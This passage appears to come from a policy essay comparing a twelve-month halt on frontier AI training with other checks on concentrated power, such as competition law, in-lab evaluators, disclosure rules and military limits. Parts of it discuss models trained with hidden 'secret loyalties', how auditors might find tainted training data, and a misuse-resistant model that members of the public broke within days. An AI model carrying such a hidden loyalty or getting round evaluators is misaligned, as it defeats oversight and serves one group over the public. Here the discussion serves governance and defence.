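Carlsmith would have developers seek approval before each new stage instead of pausing once, and would let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. This makes sense for safety, because each generation of models may bring new dangers. But it would make the approving authority permanent, whereas after a single pause it could disband.

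### A sudden jump when the pause lifts

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose of the open-source research group EleutherAI warned that a pause would make a "fast takeoff" more likely, in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. This would happen because chips and methods would build up during the pause, creating an "overhang". Belrose was concerned about AI systems gaining power, but anyone who controlled those systems would gain it too.

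The first model a company trains after a halt could be a large jump from its last one. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. If a company's chip supply grew fourfold during a twelve-month halt and its training methods became three times as efficient, its next model could have twelve times the effective compute of its last one. Without the halt, the company might have made this progress in two or three smaller steps, and rivals and regulators could have examined each model before the next.

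This would not by itself put Company A further ahead of Company B, because B accumulates chips and methods too. But if the jump lets A's models start doing most of its research, even a few weeks' head start could grow into a lasting lead.

Finke assumes governments would raise the limit gradually, which would soften the jump. If the limit began at the size of A's last run and doubled every three months, it would spread the fourfold growth in chips over six months, but A could still use the threefold gain from better methods at once.

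The stockpile may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because companies buy many of their chips to train new models and would have less reason to buy them during a halt. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, searched in late 2023 for other technologies that had quickly recovered the progress lost during a pause and found no good example. This is some evidence against Belrose, though few technologies depend on equipment that companies can stockpile as easily as chips.

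Scher and colleagues would restrict research so that methods improve much less. Their approach would probably reduce the overhang most, but it requires surveilling scientists. A government that wants to avoid a sudden jump therefore has to give the enforcers more power or keep them in place for longer.

### Halts without an end

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argued in the same 2023 debate that pushing for a pause could lead to an indefinite one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he noted that some moratoriums end quickly, like the one on recombinant DNA research, while others, like those on human cloning, become lasting bans. He thought an indefinite ban on AI would take something like a world government to maintain, since it would have to bind every country and more people could break it as computers became cheaper. That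 government could itself become a tyranny.

The shrinking thresholds support his view, at least for halts that last decades. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last that long, reply that racing ahead is more likely than a halt to lead to authoritarian rule. They argue that under current conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, with little public oversight. This reply is strong if somebody is likely to gain such control soon, and weaker if the lead keeps passing from one competitor to another.

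They also reject the idea that a halt needs a world government. The technical body would do only the work that has to be done centrally, and the United States and China would each verify the agreement separately. Separate verification protects the two countries from each other. But to Brazil or Nigeria, two governments that jointly decide who may train AI would look a lot like a world government.

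Carlsmith doubts that anything like a world government would be desirable even if it made AI safer. If he is right that governments could sustain a halt for a few years without a world government, Barnett's objection applies much more to long halts than to short ones.

Whether a halt breaks even depends heavily on its length. Suppose a halt removes 3 percentage points of risk, and its enforcers add 0.2 points for every year they keep their powers. The halt is clearly worthwhile after one year, but after fifteen it has added as much risk as it removed, unless the extra years also removed more. These numbers are invented, but any yearly risk of abuse eventually outweighs a benefit that doesn't grow.

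### Safeguards and how they fail

Splitting the work among several independent bodies, as Carlsmith suggests, would make it harder for one person to take over the whole system. One body might inspect while another sets the limits and a court hears appeals. But they are independent only if different people appoint and pay them. Under the draft treaty, the council that sets policy also appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body, and it controls the budget. Dividing that body's staff into more offices would not restrain the United States and China. Independent bodies may also block each other, in which case the halt would continue or end by default.

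If the powers to enforce a halt expire on a set date, the enforcers must ask for them again, but lawmakers often renew such powers out of habit. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 with an expiry date, lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date works better if renewal requires a new agreement between parties with opposing interests, such as the United States and China, though they may then let a useful halt lapse.

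Published criteria would make it harder for officials to favour a company or invent reasons for delay. But a company can pass a test without its system being safe. Finke describes an attempt by Zou and colleagues to build an AI system that resists misuse. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A regulator that had relied on the first test would have approved the system. But vaguer criteria would let officials interpret them as they please.

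Limits on surveillance could let inspectors check how chips are used but not read private messages, and could ban any other use of the data they collect. Such limits can be broken. A court found that FBI staff had improperly searched Section 702 data for information about Americans, including people arrested at protests in 2020. Strict limits would also make it easier to cheat on a halt. A government that doubted the inspectors' findings would probably rely more on its own spies, whom the limits would not bind.

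### The day the twelve months end

Suppose Company A is American, Company B is Chinese, and their governments have agreed to a freeze in place. Company A has spent the year buying chips and improving its methods, and its next training run is ready to start.

If the agreement expires, both companies resume frontier development immediately. Neither needs approval, so no official gains power over them. But both may jump ahead at once, and any checks the two governments failed to build during the year will still be missing.

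If both governments have to agree before anyone can resume, the kind of halt determines which one benefits from delay. A freeze preserves the American lead, so Washington would be in no hurry to resume and could ask Beijing for concessions. Under a common ceiling, China would have caught up by month six, and Beijing might prefer to prolong the tie.

If each company needs its own approval, the order matters. If A is approved three months before B, its six-month lead becomes nine months. Company C might wait longest because it has fewer lawyers and less money, and an official could use the delay to extract a favour from it. If Chinese inspectors help judge A's safety case, they may also see the methods A developed during the year, and B could soon have them.

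The two governments could avoid some of this by settling the terms at the start. They could set a deadline for applications and let all successful applicants start on the same day. They could also require fewer tests of C if it trained only up to the level of an approved model, much as drug regulators do for generics. A clause allowing withdrawal at four months' notice would make little difference, because a government that gave notice after month eight would still be waiting when the agreement ended.

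They would also have to choose between ending the halt gradually and ending it quickly. A cap that rises over six months needs inspectors for another six months, and either government might find a reason to keep them longer. The agreement could set a final date for inspections that only a new agreement could change. Any restrictions left on that date would end at once, but after several increases the jump should be smaller than under a quick ending.

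## Limiting concentrated power without a halt

A halt on training would leave some routes to unchecked power open even if its enforcers behaved well, because those routes need only the models that companies already sell. Other measures might close those routes and slow the ones that depend on stronger models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar end their report on AI-enabled coups with a list of such measures for companies and governments, which does not include a halt. They want the measures in place before AI can give real help with a coup.

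### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, stop a dominant company from shutting out rivals and, in extreme cases, ask a court to break it up. These measures mainly limit a company's market power and the profits it can spend on politics. In Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024), the head of the UK's competition authority warned of an "interconnected web" of partnerships and investments linking the largest US technology companies to AI start-ups. An authority that looked only at full mergers would miss much of the influence these links create.

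Antitrust cases are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. About a year later the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The leading AI model typically changes every few weeks, so the AI market would look very different by the time a court ruled.

Breaking up an AI company could also put a competitor in the lead. If a court split Company A in two, each half could keep a copy of A's best model but would have only half the chips. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, each half's next training run would be about eight months behind what A could have done. Company B, which was six months behind A and still has all its chips, might then overtake both halves. The US government might welcome that if B were American, but would be unlikely to seek the break-up if B were Chinese.

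Smaller interventions would probably do more. An authority could stop A from buying Company C, or a law could make data-centre owners rent chips to rivals on the same terms they give their own laboratories. The law would help C most, since C's only handicap is a lack of chips.

Rival AI companies also need a way to warn each other of dangers without forming a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and look for a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Advice from Mondaq suggests that in lawful talks, companies could keep the subject narrow, share little commercially sensitive information, continue to make their own decisions and consider whom the talks might shut out. They could also describe their plans to the Justice Department beforehand and ask whether it would object.

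### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The first step in Amodei's September proposal was to let independent evaluators from organisations such as METR work inside AI companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this as ongoing, employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Altman has backed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

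This kind of access is especially useful against secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed when they could only question a model, and did better when they could check its training data. If 3% of the training conversations are tainted, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are tainted, the chance falls to about 10%, and an evaluator would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Reading 3,000 conversations takes little work, particularly with AI to help, but the evaluator still has to recognise a tainted one.

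Evaluators could also see who uses an unreleased model and for what, so an executive could not easily reserve it for personal use. However, a company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave, and it will probably make them sign a confidentiality agreement. A law would need to protect their access, specify whom they may tell about what they find, and specify who appoints them, so that a leader could not fill the posts with allies.

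### Disclosure of unreleased models

Davidson and colleagues want companies to share information about what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the companies use their computing power. Figures on computing power might reveal a large secret project, because it would use chips that no known team could account for, but they would not reveal a narrow loyalty, because installing one takes so little computing power.

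California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments need legal infrastructure for making and applying rules as well as the rules themselves. Her examples include registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. A regulator could use the model register to learn that a model exists before anyone outside the company has used it, and the agent register to find out on whose behalf a company's thousands of agents are working.

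Public disclosure can help rivals and hostile states, so companies would have to report some of this confidentially. A president who controlled the regulator would then know more about the companies than the public or the courts did. Sending the same reports to a legislative committee, including its opposition members, would reduce that advantage.

Employees can also expose misuse, and several bills would protect those who do. This protection will become less useful as companies hand research over to AI, because fewer people will be able to notice misuse.

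### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Systems that do AI research would also refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. A company would write these rules into its model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Several independent groups would then try to make the model break them. Finally, the company would have to block access to any version without the rules, even for its senior executives. That may be the hardest step, because it restrains the people who run the company.

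Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and building AI systems to do the same would, if it worked, preserve that check when AI replaces them. But a president who postpones an election will have a lawyer who says it is legal, and a court may need weeks to decide, while an AI system has to respond immediately. The system could refuse only clear violations, much as soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and ask for a second official's approval in doubtful cases. If it refused too often, armies would not buy it. Whoever defines a clear violation gains some power over the army, which is a reason for a legislature to write the definition publicly rather than leave it to a company.

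### Limits on armies and police

Governments can also restrict their own use of AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that government AI not serve partisan interests. With four equal suppliers, a loyalty hidden in one company's models would affect only a quarter of the systems. That might still be too many, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. A rule would therefore have to limit the absolute number of systems under one person's command.

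Limits on the government's power work only if the government obeys them. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over issues including the military use of language models in lethal autonomous weapons. On 26 March a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. A supplier can therefore resist in court, but few would want to risk such a fight, and another supplier may accept the government's terms.

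The title of LawAI's paper refers to the Senate's power to approve or reject a president's appointments. A similar procedure for major government uses of AI would let the legislature reject a system before officials came to depend on it. It could cover surveillance with today's models, which a halt on training would not affect. But it would be a weak check when the president's party controls the legislature.

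### Sharing strong models

Exclusive access to a model is less dangerous if others have equally good models. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing capabilities with several independent groups. For instance, courts, auditors and the legislature's investigators could get a new model on the same day as the president's staff. The company supplying the model could still cut them off unless a law or contract required it to serve them.

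Publishing a model's weights prevents that, but it also spreads the model's dangerous abilities and lets users train it to ignore its rules about obeying the law. Publishing strong models therefore undermines the previous two measures.

Delaying the release of open models does not resolve the conflict. An open model's effect on the balance of power depends on how close it is to the best closed model, while the damage it can do depends on its own abilities. A model two years behind the frontier would be little use to an opposition party facing a government with the newest one, yet it might still help someone attack a hospital's network. Delay helps only if hospitals and other likely targets use the time to improve their defences.

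### Several projects instead of one

Governments could also refuse to let frontier development merge into one project. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralisation unless other risks make it necessary, and want any central project to have strong safeguards against a coup.

More projects also mean more people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose each project's leader has a 5% chance of trying. With four projects, the chance that at least one tries is about 19%. Four projects are safer than one only if rivals cut each attempt's chance of success to less than about a quarter of what it would be with a single project.

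That seems plausible while the projects are only months apart, because rivals can test each other's models and help a government defend itself. It is much less plausible if one project is far ahead. Having several projects also pressures each of them to move quickly, which leaves evaluators less time with each model.

### The White House accord

The United States has started on some of these measures, mostly to prevent accidents and attacks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

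Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The government does not appoint the auditors, and there is no common testing method. The six signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which gives them a say over practices that smaller rivals may later have to follow.

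American companies already choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect those auditors, and the accord has no equivalent. A company's board committee is also a poor check on a founder who, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

### The FRONTIER Act and the states

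The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

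The bill grew out of a discussion draft that the two representatives released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required independent audits every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A fine of that size is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in August, so it would deter a large company only if violations were numerous or prolonged.

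The draft's main weakness as a check on power was its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk had to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. It also had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducted a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight. If an executive used a loyal model to take over a government without bloodshed, the takeover might fall outside this definition, particularly since a human would be giving the orders, and auditors could find the company fully compliant. Adding illegal attempts to gain or keep power to the definition would let the same auditors look for secret loyalties and misuse by executives.

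Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit rules would directly check the process that might turn a small lead into a large one. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

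The original bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The new version would keep state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal rules do. This matters for concentrated power because a president who gained control of the federal regulator would not also control the states' regulators.

### What the new Congress can do

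The Democrats will take over Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump resists rules that might hinder the AI industry, and overriding his veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals, but found no consensus among Democrats on which would make it into a final bill.

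Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and allied groups plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. A committee could also demand a list of a company's unreleased models and the names of those who have used them. Companies might fight such a demand in court, but it is probably the quickest way to get outside scrutiny without their consent.

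### The argument that time is short

Supporters of a halt reply that these measures take time and political strength, and that both shrink as AI companies grow. The June draft became eleven bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process". During roughly the same months, Claude took on a much larger share of Anthropic's research. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which campaigns to halt all frontier AI development and is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. He argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

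This argument is more persuasive about time than about politics. The industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November. Purser is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago. One reply on *AI-enabled coups* suggests that powerful people have a selfish reason to support checks, because only one small group can win by seizing power and anyone who hopes to be in it will probably lose.

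A halt would also need more political support than most of these measures. Representative Sam Liccardo said at the conference Saxena covered that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company would support "whatever we can get through", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. If Congress cannot pass rules the industry accepts, it is unlikely to pass a halt the industry opposes. That could change after a serious accident, when a halt might be easier to demand than a detailed law on audits.

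### How the measures compare

The speeds in this table are rough judgements, and assume that the people who have to act want to.

| Measure | Route it blocks best | Speed | Can people undo it? | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition enforcement | Profits that become political power | Months for a merger, years for a break-up | A blocked merger can go ahead later; a break-up is hard to undo | Competition authorities and courts |
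| Evaluators inside laboratories | Exclusive access and secret loyalties | Weeks if companies agree | Yes, too easily if access is voluntary | Evaluators and whoever appoints them |
| Disclosure of unreleased models | Exclusive access and a growing lead | Weeks by subpoena, a year or more by law | Yes, but not what rivals have learned | Whoever receives the reports |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | AI in place of soldiers and officials | Probably a year or more to test | Yes, by retraining | Whoever writes the rules |
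| Limits on armies and police | AI in place of soldiers and officials | A year or more | Yes, by repeal | Legislature and courts |
| Controlled access for several institutions | Exclusive access | Weeks | Yes | Whoever decides which institutions qualify |
| Open weights | Exclusive access and market power | Immediate | No | Anyone with enough compute, including attackers |
| Several frontier projects | A growing lead and secret loyalties | Already in place | Yes, and a merger would be hard to reverse | Each project's leaders keep theirs |
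| Twelve-month halt on training | A growing lead | Immediate once agreed | Yes, if it has a fixed end | Inspectors and whoever gives approval to resume |

Of these measures, only a halt directly stops a leader from pulling ahead through automated research. Disclosure would just warn others that it was happening. But a halt does little about armies, police or profits.

### Combining them with a temporary halt

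Evaluators and tests of whether AI obeys the law would benefit most from a halt. Without one, an audit every six months may examine a model that the company has already replaced. Under a freeze in place, the model that evaluators test in month two would still be the company's best in month twelve. But further training during the halt could change the model's behavior, so evaluators would have to test it again before the halt ends.

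A halt would also give governments leverage. At present, a company can refuse to answer an evaluator's questions and carry on. If it needed approval to resume, it would have a strong reason to open its training data and its records of who uses which model. To keep officials from demanding other favours, the agreement should list in advance what evaluators may ask for.

Limits on military and police use don't require a halt, and waiting for one would be a mistake because the limits apply to today's models. Competition cases would barely get started in twelve months, but a quick block on mergers would matter more during a halt, when C may be running out of money. Open weights are harder to judge. If B published its model during a freeze in place, the model would stay six months behind A's instead of falling further behind, so publishing would do more for the balance of power than it would without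 a freeze, but people could also spend the year learning to misuse the model.

In the invented example, Washington and Beijing could require A, B and C to admit evaluators in the first month, before any of them has a new model to hide. Each government would probably insist on approving the evaluators in its own country, and the other would doubt their independence. Teams from both countries might be more credible, but they would see research methods that A wants to keep from B. The teams could start with training data and usage records, which reveal less about those methods and are the most likely places to find a secret loyalty or an executive's private use.
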